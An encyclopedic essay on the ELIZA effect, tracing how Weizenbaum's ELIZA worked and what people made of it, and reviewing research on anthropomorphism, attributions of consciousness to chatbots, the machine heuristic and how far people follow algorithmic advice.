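# Deference to machines believed to be smart: the ELIZA effect, automation bias and trust in AI advice

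## ELIZA and the question it raised

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Most people today know it as the first chatbot. In its famous version, it played a psychotherapist. In *ELIZA* (1966), the paper describing the program, Weizenbaum remarked on how easily a machine could produce "the illusion of understanding, hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". He saw "a certain danger" in this because people were making more and more important decisions in response to computer output. Whoever is responsible for such a decision has to keep judging how far to believe the machine, much as somebody typing to ELIZA does.

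His remark uses the words "hence perhaps" to join the claim that people credit a machine with more understanding than it has to the claim that they then accept its judgement in place of their own. Either could be true without the other. Someone might find a program perceptive and still ignore its opinion on anything that mattered, or think it stupid and follow it anyway because it is usually right or because checking is a nuisance. So ELIZA raised the question of whether people follow a machine because it seems to understand, and when they are wrong to follow it.

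In 1962, while working at General Electric, Weizenbaum published an article of about two pages in the trade magazine *Datamation* called "How to make a computer appear intelligent", with the stress on "appear". It described a strategy for gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Weizenbaum thought the strategy simple, and was interested in the program's "wonderful illusion of spontaneity". *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) reprints the article's opening, where Weizenbaum took up a suggestion by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that an activity looks intelligent to people who cannot see how it produces its results. Once they do see, they feel a little fooled and call it merely mechanical. From this Weizenbaum derived a mock score for the programmer of an "artificially intelligent" program, equal to the percentage of observers who fall for it multiplied by the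 time they need to catch on. He added that programs so tangled that their own programmers lose track of them would have the highest IQs.

Weizenbaum likewise began the 1966 paper by writing that a program's magic crumbles once its workings are explained plainly enough. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and comes to regard the program as a curiosity. He wanted his paper to change how readers saw ELIZA in the same way.

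### How the program worked

Users sat at a typewriter connected to a large IBM computer that served many people at once. They typed a sentence or two and pressed the return key twice, and the computer typed a reply. The ELIZA program had no built-in subject matter. Its role as a therapist came entirely from a script called DOCTOR, a list of keywords and rules that the program read in as data. There were also scripts in Welsh and German.

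The program first scanned the input from left to right and looked up each word in its dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about fifty keywords. When the program reached a comma or full stop, it deleted the rest of the message if it had already found a keyword, and otherwise deleted what came before. It therefore worked on only a single phrase or sentence from each message.

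When a phrase contained several keywords, the program chose the one with the highest rank, a number that the script's author could assign to each keyword. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me", where both "I" and "everybody" may be keywords. If the program acted on "I", it would give a dull reply such as "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum reasoned that people who talk about "everybody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind, so he ranked "everybody" higher than "I", and the reply became "Who in particular are you thinking of".

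Each keyword came with decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting a sentence into parts, and each template came with reassembly rules for building a reply out of the parts. The paper works through the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The template is (0 YOU 0 ME), in which a zero stands for any number of words. Laid against the sentence, it gives four parts:

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
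|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0 | YOU | 0 | ME |
| Sentence | It seems that | you | hate | me |

The reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The program replaces the 3 with the third part, "hate", and returns "What makes you think I hate you". It drops "It seems that" and doesn't use the meaning of "hate". If the user had typed "It seems that you polish me", the same two rules would have returned "What makes you think I polish you". Weizenbaum compared the procedure to a foreigner with little English but a good ear, who understands only "you" and "me" and wants to appear interested.

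If a template did not match a sentence, the program tried the keyword's next template, and so on down to a catch-all such as (0 YOU 0), which matched any sentence containing the keyword. For example, (0 YOU 0 ME) did not match "It seems that you hate" because the sentence has no "me". A nonzero number required exactly that many words, so (0 YOU 1 ME) matched "you hate me" but not "you hate and love me".

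The example leaves out one step the DOCTOR script needed. During the scan, the program also swapped first and second person, so "You are very helpful" became "I are very helpful". It then used the template (0 I are 0) to pick out the last two words and replied "What makes you think I am very helpful". Most templates had several reassembly rules, and the program used them all before repeating one, so a user who said the same kind of thing twice got different answers.

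When the input held no keyword, ELIZA either printed a stock remark that fit anywhere, such as "Please go on" or "I see", or returned to something the user had said earlier. The second response made more of an impression. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program stored an extra, transformed copy of the sentence in a queue. If the user later typed something without a keyword and an internal counter stood at the right value, the program printed the oldest item in the queue.

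The end of the paper's sample conversation shows the effect. A young woman says early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Many lines later, while discussing her father, she types "Bullies", and ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The reply reads like a therapist's insight. A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum pointed out that it was the only reply in the conversation that drew on anything earlier. ELIZA's other replies each responded to the sentence just before them. Readers had supplied any other continuity they saw.

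### A therapist may know nothing

Much of DOCTOR's apparent intelligence came from its role as a therapist. It imitated the school of Carl Rogers, whose therapists let the client lead and reflect the client's statements back for more thought. Weizenbaum wanted a conversation in which one party could know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he says "Tell me about boats", Weizenbaum wrote, you assume he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. In most other settings the same reply would reveal the speaker's ignorance. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* (2026), Weizenbaum told a newspaper years later that with ten more minutes' thought he might have come up with a bartender.

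Weizenbaum insisted that it is the speaker who makes the assumption about the boats. To keep the sense that someone is listening, people credit their partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, whether or not the partner has them. They do this with other people too. An odd reply may even improve their opinion of the partner, because they work out a clever reason for it. But as these excuses accumulate and start to contradict each other, the speaker may decide that the partner is not so smart after all.

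Weizenbaum explained in 1967 that people using DOCTOR for the first time were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were really talking to one, and never to leave that role. When they did leave it, the replies got worse remarkably quickly.

DOCTOR, the version of ELIZA that became famous, was built to hide its failures, and Weizenbaum thought this the wrong aim for any program meant to be useful. He argued that a real test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what you say, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything users typed. His next version, which he described in 1967, let users find out where its competence stopped. A user gave it the formulas for circles and spheres and asked for the area of a ball with a radius of 10. The program asked whether it should treat the ball as a circle, and the user typed no. It then asked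 about a sphere, and when the user typed yes, it printed the number. When the user misspelt a word in German, it replied that it did not understand.

### What people did with it

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper contains little about how people reacted beyond one sentence, which reports that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not report how many there were, who they were, how long they had typed or what anyone had told them beforehand. He normally asked people to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, so it would be useful to know whether these subjects had the same instruction. Someone who thinks that a person is typing the replies in another room is mistaken about who is there, but is not overrating a computer. That would require knowing that it is a machine and believing that it understands.

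In the 1967 version of the story, Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew that she was talking to a machine. One day she asked to try it. After a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as proof of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding.

Weizenbaum told the story of his secretary for the rest of his life, and it changed. In a recording that the podcast 99% Invisible broadcast in 2019, Weizenbaum himself invites her to his office and sits her down at the keyboard, and he is looking over her shoulder when she asks him to leave. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), a blog post by David Berry for the Eliza Archaeology project, compares the printed accounts. By 1976 Weizenbaum was writing that brief contact with a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal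 people". Berry's group has searched the MIT archives for the secretary's name without success. Later writers often assume that she was also the young woman in the sample conversation, but there is no firm evidence for this. Drafts of the sample from 1965 have different lines, some with handwritten corrections, so the published version is not a plain transcript. Berry thinks Weizenbaum probably put it together from several conversations.

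Even if the 1967 version is accurate in every detail, it does not establish what the secretary believed. She was typing something personal while her employer watched, and a person might ask for the same privacy to write in a diary without believing that the diary understands. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum claims more broadly that students and colleagues confided in ELIZA and still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained how it worked. If so, he was wrong in 1966 to expect an explanation to dispel the illusion. But this claim also rests on recollection, and nobody appears to have counted how many people reacted this way.

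The psychiatrists, however, did propose handing therapy over to computers. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford and a friend of Weizenbaum's, had worked in a large state hospital where patients might see a therapist once a month. He imagined a time-shared computer that would treat several hundred patients an hour, with human therapists staying on to design and run the system. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of terminals, like telephone booths, where anyone could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session.

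Weizenbaum's first response was mild. He wrote in 1967 that psychotherapy was not his field, that the work might conceivably have some therapeutic use, and that technical problems would delay any such use for a very long time. By the 1980s he was calling computer psychiatry "an obscene idea".

Colby could support the use of programs as therapists without being fooled into thinking that ELIZA understood anyone. Many therapists held that a patient could only improve with a live human in the room, and Colby replied in a television interview that this was an opinion, not a fact. He may also have counted on the programs' resemblance to a person; Smithsonian magazine reports that he expected them to work well because patients would find them hard to tell from human therapists. Either way, his claim was about whether patients get better, which can be tested. John McCarthy, one of the founders of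 AI research, made the same point against Weizenbaum, arguing that using programs as therapists would be moral if it cured people. A person can have reasons for relying on a machine that do not depend on believing it understands, and Weizenbaum and Colby disagreed partly about whether such reasons are enough.

None of these stories shows anyone following ELIZA's advice, since DOCTOR asked questions and repeated statements but recommended nothing. The anecdotes give some loose support to the claim that people read understanding into the program. They provide no evidence about the step from understanding to judgement, which Weizenbaum introduced with "perhaps".

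### The experiments nobody ran

Weizenbaum knew that he had observations but no experimental results. His 1966 paper lists several possible experiments. Researchers could tell people that a human was typing the replies, then find out how the script had to read to keep them believing it. They could make ELIZA systematically worse and see when people stopped believing, or they could vary the opening instruction. They could also tell people that they were talking to a machine and ask afterward what they had come to believe about it. Making the program worse by steps would have been especially informative, since it would have measured how closely people's belief in a machine follows its actual performance.

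An outline for a paper on such experiments, signed by Weizenbaum, turned up in the MIT archives a few years ago. It starts from the observation that people can feel understood when the other party has taken in only a fragment of what they said. As far as Shrager could establish, the paper never got beyond a draft, and Weizenbaum did none of the work himself. His colleagues at MIT used ELIZA mainly for teaching.

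Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital ran ELIZA with their own script to hold one side of a conversation constant while they studied the other. The researchers noticed that people kept arguing about whether the computer was intelligent, but they treated this as a distraction from their subject. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who worked with the team for a time in the late 1960s, was interested in what they had set aside. He studied how users make sense of a program's replies themselves and come away feeling that they have had a real conversation. He never published the research.

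For decades nobody could rerun the original ELIZA. Weizenbaum had published the script but not the program's code, and within a few years most people who used ELIZA were using a copy. A programmer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote one that spread over the early computer network ARPAnet, and a hobby magazine published a version for home computers in 1977. Shrager and an MIT archivist found a printout of Weizenbaum's own code in 2021. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team corrected a one-character error and got the program running in December 2024 on an emulation of the old IBM machine. The printout lacks several features that the 1966 paper describes, including the stack that ordered keywords by rank. Some of the people in the anecdotes may therefore have reacted to a cruder program than the published one.

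### Fooled, or playing along

With so little data, writers have used the same few stories to support quite different accounts. *If software is narrative*, a study of ELIZA's reputation, describes competing narratives about the program that went well beyond how it worked.

Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on interpretation, the process by which people give meaning to what they meet, and never set out to build a chatbot. In this account, DOCTOR was only a demonstration. Shrager points to the gomoku article, the signed outline, and the title of the 1966 paper, which describes a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine. There is good evidence that the outline existed, but Weizenbaum planned experiments and never ran one, so his intentions are open to argument. He also later gave the historian Pamela McCorduck a simpler explanation,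 that he wanted to see what pattern-matching could do with English sentences.

Shrager denies that ELIZA's users suffered from any abnormal lapse. In his view, people interpret all the time, often wrongly, and usually correct themselves easily as soon as it matters. If he is right, the danger lies in situations where users don't correct a mistaken first impression of a machine, rather than in the first impression itself. They may fail to correct it because nothing prompts them to, or because they have no way of finding out that it is wrong.

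The sociologist Sherry Turkle watched people use ELIZA and wrote about them in *The Second Self* (1984). Some tried hard to trick the program and expose it as a mere machine. Many more avoided questions they knew would confuse it, which Turkle attributed to a wish to keep the illusion going. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 2.3*, remembers that as a teenager he soon started to play with the program to see what it would do. He grants that a first encounter can suggest an enormously complex system underneath, but argues that longer use invites games with language. He also argues that Weizenbaum and later commentators left this out because it would have complicated their discussions.

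Turkle's careful users and the teenage Wardrip-Fruin both knew what they were dealing with, which counts against treating ELIZA as evidence of mass delusion. It also fits Weizenbaum's remark that the replies stopped making sense once a user dropped the role. Although it does no harm with a toy therapist, playing along makes a program harder to judge, because users who avoid its weak spots to keep a conversation pleasant learn less about them than users who look for them.

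Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam objected to the story about the secretary on other grounds. She told 99% Invisible that it had always sounded to her "soaked in arrogance", as if the point were how stupid the woman had been. Miriam thought the secretary badly needed a place to put her feelings and took the one on offer, and that her father had missed this completely. On this reading, the secretary's behaviour came from her need and had little to do with her opinion of the program. The anecdote is not enough to show which of them was right, because it consists of a single request to leave the room.

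### The ELIZA effect, and some terms

The phrase "ELIZA effect" came later. IEEE Spectrum credits Weizenbaum with it, but the Eliza Archaeology project places the coinage after his account of the phenomenon, and people were using the phrase in online forums by 1991. The usual definitions come from two books published in 1995. In *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words, that computers put together. In his example, a naive customer might think a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" is grateful. In *Life on the Screen*, Turkle described a general tendency to "treat responsive computer programs as more intelligent than they really are", and thought that very small amounts of interactivity were enough to trigger it.

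Hofstadter's definition is narrower and more useful for questions about conversation. He describes the ELIZA effect as the tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than the program has. Both definitions require a standard for how much the program really understands. That was easy to set for ELIZA, which understood practically nothing, so any credit for understanding was too much. It is harder for today's chatbots. Herbert Lin, a technology scholar at Stanford, told Smithsonian magazine that comparing them to ELIZA is like comparing a 747 to the Wright brothers' plane. When a system is often right, users can also err by believing it too little.

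Weizenbaum's word "credibility" covers both what people think of a machine and whether they act on its advice, but it helps to have a separate word for each. Trust is an attitude, the belief that an adviser is competent and well-meaning, and researchers measure it by asking people. Reliance is acting on the advice, and researchers measure it by watching what people do. A clerk who thinks poorly of a program may still follow it all day because her manager expects her to, in which case she relies on it without trusting it. Deference means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own.

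Suppose a program gives advice in ten cases and is right in eight. A man who follows it every time goes wrong twice. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance. A warier woman follows it in five of the eight good cases and neither of the bad ones. She avoids both errors but turns down three correct answers. Rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. Calibration is the match between how much people rely on an adviser and how often it is right.

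A user can rely on a program as often as it is right and still make mistakes. If the program is right in eight of ten cases and the user follows it in a random eight, the user will on average accept 1.6 wrong answers and reject 1.6 right ones. To do better, the user has to be able to tell the program's wrong answers from its right ones, which is harder when the program's replies hide its misunderstandings, as DOCTOR's did.

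## Why people see a mind in a machine that talks

Psychologists and philosophers have several explanations for why people credit a talking machine with a mind. These explanations differ on who will do so, how long the impression will last, and whether it is a mistake.

### Making sense of a reply

As Weizenbaum's example of the boats showed, listeners supply much of the meaning of a reply themselves. They do this by assuming that the reply is relevant. If you ask a colleague whether she is coming to lunch and she answers, "I have a train at one," you understand that she isn't. To understand this, you have to form an idea of her plans and what she knows. If you interpret a machine's reply in the same way, you form an idea of the machine's plans and what it knows.

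People see minds in things on very little evidence. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and circles, and the viewers saw a story of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Words prompt this response much more strongly. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the tendency "linguistic pareidolia", after seeing faces in clouds, and think that knowing you are talking to a computer may not be enough to stop it. Until recently, it was safe to infer a mind from fluent talk. Descartes held that the only reliable outward sign of thought was using words suitably across the endlessly varied situations people meet, and for centuries no machine came close to doing that.

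If the impression of a mind comes from interpretation, it should last as long as the replies make sense. ELIZA's users could end it by dropping the role of patient. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of a speaker soon disappears with ELIZA but survives conversation with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Freire and colleagues object that models can lose accuracy in long conversations. They also point out that a machine that never breaks the impression might simply produce a stronger ELIZA effect.

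### Politeness towards a computer

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and their colleagues developed a different account, known as "computers are social actors" (CASA). They argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, whatever they believe about the machines. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass explained this by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that acted socially was a person, so people had no need to check.

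They denied that this was anthropomorphism, which they took to mean a mistaken belief that objects are human, and which they thought was rare. Their participants knew that computers had no feelings but treated them as if they did. By this account, everyone, including experts, should respond socially even to quite crude machines. People can override this response, but only with effort, and not easily when they are tired or distracted.

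The best-known experiment in the programme tested politeness. If a teacher asks you how good her lesson was, you will probably be kinder than if somebody else asks. The researchers wanted to know whether people would also be kinder to a computer that asked about itself. Heyselaar (2023) describes and repeats the original procedure, published in 1994, in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

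The original participants were thirty Stanford students who used computers daily. In a tutoring session, a computer showed each of them twenty facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on the first date, and the students marked how much they already knew about each. The researchers said that the computer was choosing facts to suit the student, but everyone got the same twenty. The computer then gave a multiple-choice test of twelve questions and showed every student a score of eight right answers. As it reviewed the answers, it displayed praise for its own teaching, such as "this computer performed extremely well". The text never used the word "I", and the computer had no face or voice.

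Finally, the students rated the tutoring and the scoring on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm". Ten answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. Students who answered on the same computer scored 5.6 on an index of how positive their ratings were, and those who used the other computer scored 4.5. The first group's ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

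Heyselaar repeated the two computer conditions in 2022 with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original script. Both groups scored 5.7. She concludes that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and that the response then wears off. In the early 1990s even daily users mostly typed documents and e-mail, and a computer that commented on its own performance was a novelty. If she is right, the evolutionary explanation is doubtful, because thirty years is too short a time for human brains to have evolved out of the response.

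But Heyselaar did not vary novelty, so her explanation for the missing effect is a guess. The original study had only ten people in each group, so its result may have been a fluke. Her participants may also have been polite on both computers, since, as she mentions, people used to networked machines may assume that one computer can see what they type on another. That would fit the scores, which barely changed between the two studies for the same-computer group, from 5.6 to 5.7, but rose from 4.5 to 5.7 for the group that was supposed to be frank. Dutch students in 2022 differ from Stanford students in the 1990s in so many ways that this comparison is only suggestive.

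Other experiments count against the claim that people treat computers just like people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to defer to or appease an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. In *One size fits all?*, a 2026 study of robots, participants did not show robots the same consideration that people show each other. Chatbots may be different, because *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that people can be expected to treat them like people, since they are still new and give much richer social cues than a 1990s desktop did.

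### Why some machines seem more human than others

A reflex that everybody has cannot explain why people see more of a mind in some machines than in others, or why some people see more than their neighbours do. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of these differences in *On seeing human* (2007). They named three factors:

- **Knowledge about humans.** People know more about being human than about being anything else, and they fall back on that knowledge when something reminds them of a person. A chatbot has no body, but *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships* lists linguistic, emotional and relational cues that can do the same job.
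- **The wish to understand and predict.** Ascribing motives to a thing makes its behaviour seem less random, so a machine that behaves erratically should seem to have more of a mind.
- **The wish for company.** Lonely people should see more of a mind than people with plenty of friends.

In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested the second factor by asking 49 students how often their computers went wrong and how much the computers seemed to have minds of their own. Students who reported more problems tended to see more of a mind in their computers, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.34 in a second group of 63 students, who were asked about "beliefs and desires" instead of minds.

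Frequent crashes may be correlated with other factors, such as owning an old computer, so the researchers next varied predictability themselves. They described 30 gadgets to 32 people. One was Clocky, a furry alarm clock that either runs away or jumps on you when you press snooze. Some participants read that the owner could program which of these it did, and others read that it might do either. People rated the unpredictable gadgets 2.02 out of 7 on average for having minds, intentions and emotions, compared with 1.69 for the predictable ones.

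Both numbers are close to the bottom of the scale, where 1 meant "not at all". The participants, who were told to take the questions literally, did not really think that alarm clocks have free will. They also rated the unpredictable gadgets as less efficient, at 3.34 against 4.11. Someone who complains that a crashing computer has a mind of its own is unlikely to ask it for advice. For Weizenbaum's "hence perhaps" to hold, people would have to see a machine as intelligent, not merely as having a mind. This theory mostly concerns whether they see it as human.

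The evidence that loneliness leads people to see a mind in chatbots is indirect. Waytz and colleagues cite studies in which lonely people saw more humanity in pets and gadgets, and people made to feel lonely described their pets as more human. These findings fit Miriam Weizenbaum's view that the secretary needed an outlet for her feelings.

### When talk of beliefs is useful

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance" makes such attributions look sensible. You take this stance when you predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted on them reasonably. Dennett gives the example of a chess program. You can guess its next move far better by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" that a bishop is in danger than by tracing the electricity through its circuits. In Freire and colleagues' summary, the stance also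 applies to people and animals, and taking it doesn't commit you to any view of what the program really is.

On this account, people talk about a machine's beliefs whenever that is the easiest way to predict what it will do, and they may keep doing so after learning how it works. A chess programmer who has read every line of the code still can't work through it during a game to predict the program's next move. Weizenbaum expected a program to stop seeming magical once it was explained, but that was more plausible for a program as small as ELIZA.

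The stance can also be tested by checking its predictions. ELIZA fails this test. If DOCTOR had wanted to understand its users, "It seems that you polish me" should have baffled it, but its reply can be predicted word for word from the keyword rules. A modern chatbot does much better. Someone who assumes that it "knows" French and "wants" to help can guess fairly well what it will do with a French menu. The stance is less reliable for predicting mistakes. Freire and colleagues cite research in which models failed at tasks even though the information they needed was encoded inside them, which we wouldn't expect of a person who knows the answer and wants to give it.

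### Thinking and feeling

People can credit a machine with intelligence, meaning the ability to reason, plan or know things, or with experience, meaning the ability to feel pain or pleasure or to be conscious. Someone can believe that a chatbot knows a great deal of medicine but feels nothing, and many people hold roughly the opposite view of their dogs. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a large body of research in which consciousness is separable from intelligence, language and other traits that accompany it in humans.

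In everyday judgement, people link intelligence with consciousness. The same paper lists eight features of chatbots that researchers have identified as prompting people to see consciousness. They include logical reasoning, knowledge and fluency, as well as empathy and emotionality. A clever answer may therefore make a chatbot seem conscious.

Public surveys have mostly asked about experience. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2025) found that the public saw a surprising amount of mind in AI, based on a nationally representative Sentience Institute survey of 3,500 Americans. According to the lifestyle site BroBible, a fifth of them believed that some AI was already sentient, and more, 30%, believed that artificial general intelligence, able to do any task a human can, already existed. The answers date from 2021 to 2023 and concern whether such systems exist anywhere, not what people think of the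 chatbot they use.

In a survey by Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, and a colleague, two-thirds of respondents at least allowed that ChatGPT might be conscious to some degree. Futurism overstated this result when it reported that two-thirds seemed to believe ChatGPT was conscious. Such answers are also hard to interpret, because a respondent may hold a firm belief or only be describing what the conversation felt like. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically sorted out these possibilities, and argues that in many cases people are to blame for attributing consciousness to a chatbot.

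Experts are much more doubtful. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Freire and colleagues cite, about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was a 1% chance that a system with subjective experience existed in 2024, a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100.

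Freire and colleagues also report that people who use LLMs more often, and know them better, are more willing to call them conscious. If the impression came only from novelty, as Heyselaar suggests it did for desktop computers, it should have faded among regular users. But people who feel that somebody is there may use LLMs more often for that reason, and a one-time survey cannot show whether the frequent use or the impression came first.

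### Is it still an illusion?

The word "illusion" is harder to apply to chatbots that give correct answers to hard questions than it was to ELIZA.

Some researchers think fluent language is poor evidence of understanding, however good it gets. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and eventually takes the place of one of the pair. It can chat plausibly for a long time, but it fails when a good answer depends on connecting the words to things on land that it could never observe. Goddu and colleagues say that LLMs "don't know anything" in the human sense, and that talk of even partial knowledge misleads people about what the systems cannot do.

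Other researchers argue that a model can develop a usable representation of a subject by learning to predict text about it, or of a game by learning to predict its moves. Li and colleagues trained a small language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed. Freire and colleagues, who describe both sides, warn that finding information inside a model does not prove that the model uses it. The effect of altering the board representation largely answers that objection for Othello, but the experiment does not show how far language models form and use such representations in other subjects, such as medicine.

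People taking advice from a machine often don't need to know whether it understands. If a woman thinks a chatbot is good at tax questions, its record on tax questions shows whether she is right, whatever "understanding" turns out to require. But even if she is right, she may have formed her opinion for a bad reason. If she was impressed by how well the chatbot writes, she will be just as impressed on subjects where its answers are poor, because it writes equally well about those.

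A machine's claims about its feelings can't be checked against a record. A model trained on human writing will produce sentences about joy and loneliness whether or not it feels either, so those sentences alone should not persuade anyone that it does. Freire and colleagues consider it an open question whether a future system could be conscious, but they find that human-like dialogue is not sufficient grounds for attributing human-like experience to current systems.

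### What people expect of machines

People also bring general ideas about machines to a conversation. S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, calls these ideas the "machine heuristic", meaning a mental rule of thumb about machines. In its positive form, the rule is that machines are precise and objective, so people should believe their output. In its negative form, the rule is that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and miss emotions, so people should discount their output on anything that takes a human touch. The positive form can lead people to trust a machine even if they don't think it resembles a person. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automated fact-checkers in an experiment with 291 American adults, and found that people trusted an interface more when it triggered the positive form more strongly.

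*Chat but Verify* examines what happens to the negative form when a machine talks like a person. Liao and Sundar told 477 online participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a prepared set and received an answer containing false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The participants then rated how credible they found the answer.

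People who got the chattier version trusted it more. The researchers think the style kept the negative machine heuristic from coming to mind, so people forgot their usual reservations about machines. The experiment is good evidence that style raised trust, because the researchers varied style directly. They did not vary the heuristic separately, so its role is an inference. Participants rated their trust but did not have to decide whether to give up chemotherapy, so the study did not measure reliance.

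The same experiment gave some participants a button for checking whether evidence backed the assistant's answer. Some could choose whether to click it, while others had to click before going on. Other participants had no such tool or saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. McVerry (2026) reports for Penn State in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of the people with a choice used the button. Trust fell only among those who clicked, and the warning icon alone did not lower it.

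People who click an optional button may already have had doubts, so the compulsory version better tests whether checking itself lowers trust. The assistant's information was always false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The design therefore cannot show whether the tool would help people tell good answers from bad ones or just make them more suspicious of both. The effect of an optional check also depends on whether people use it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people fact-checking tools alongside a chatbot and found that some always checked its answers and others never did.

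## Whether believing a machine smart makes people follow it

Finding out whether a machine's advice changed what people did is harder than asking them what they think of the machine. If a program suggests a rent of £900 a month for a flat and the landlord charges £900, he may have followed the program or already had that figure in mind. Counting how often people agree with a machine therefore doesn't measure how much they rely on it.

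### Measuring the pull of advice

Researchers usually get around this problem by asking for an answer twice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe the usual arrangement, the judge-advisor system. One person, the judge, first answers alone. The judge then sees an adviser's answer and gives a final one. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

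weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that there are 60 people in a photograph of a crowd. A program says 100, and she settles on 80. She has moved 20 of the 40 between her guess and the program's, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 60, 1 if she had switched to 100, and −0.25 if she had moved away from the advice to 50. The formula divides by zero when judge and adviser agree from the start, so those cases provide no information. For a choice between two options, the nearest equivalent is the share of disagreements in which the judge switches.

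The weight measures how far someone changed their estimate in response to the advice, but not whether the change was wise. If the photograph had 70 people in it, the woman's first estimate was 10 too low and her second was 10 too high, so the advice made her no more accurate.

People who answer a question twice may change their answer even without advice. To measure the effect of advice, researchers therefore need a comparison group that gets no advice, or different advice.

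### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported a seemingly opposite reaction, algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

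*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) reviews studies in which people often rejected an algorithm they knew was more accurate, and lost money by doing so. In other studies it reviews, people confidently followed algorithms whose workings they knew almost nothing about.

The findings conflict partly because the studies gave participants different tasks. Aversion often appears when people choose between a human forecaster and an algorithm, and appreciation when they see the advice and can adjust their own answer towards it. Someone might choose the human if asked, but still be swayed by the algorithm's number after seeing it.

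People's willingness to follow an algorithm also depends on whether they have seen it fail. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite research in which people expected nearly perfect performance from algorithms, lost trust in them quickly after an error, and more readily excused the same error in a human. If so, people who think highly of a machine may follow it willingly at first but drop it sooner, because a mistake they would expect from a colleague contradicts what they believed about the machine.

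People who know a field well tend to discount algorithms more than novices do, and people appreciate an algorithm more when it comes with signs of expertise. People are most reluctant to accept algorithms in morally charged fields such as medicine, criminal justice and war. Over-reliance is more common in structured, predictable tasks.

An apparent dislike of AI in medicine may come from greater confidence in doctors rather than extra distrust of machines. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes a study of health and financial decisions in which participants strongly preferred human experts, especially for health. They were equally willing to follow an AI in both fields, but more willing to follow a human expert on health than on money.

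Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people's willingness to rely on an algorithm depended more on how effective they thought it was than on how uneasy it made them. This result, which Protte and Mir Djawadi include in their review, bears directly on Weizenbaum's "hence perhaps". Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Do humans trust advice more if it comes from AI?*, likewise found that beliefs about an AI's performance influenced whether online workers trusted its advice. Once these workers had accepted AI advice, they treated it much as they treated advice from other people. People's opinions of a machine may therefore have more effect on whether they accept its advice than on how much they then change their judgment.

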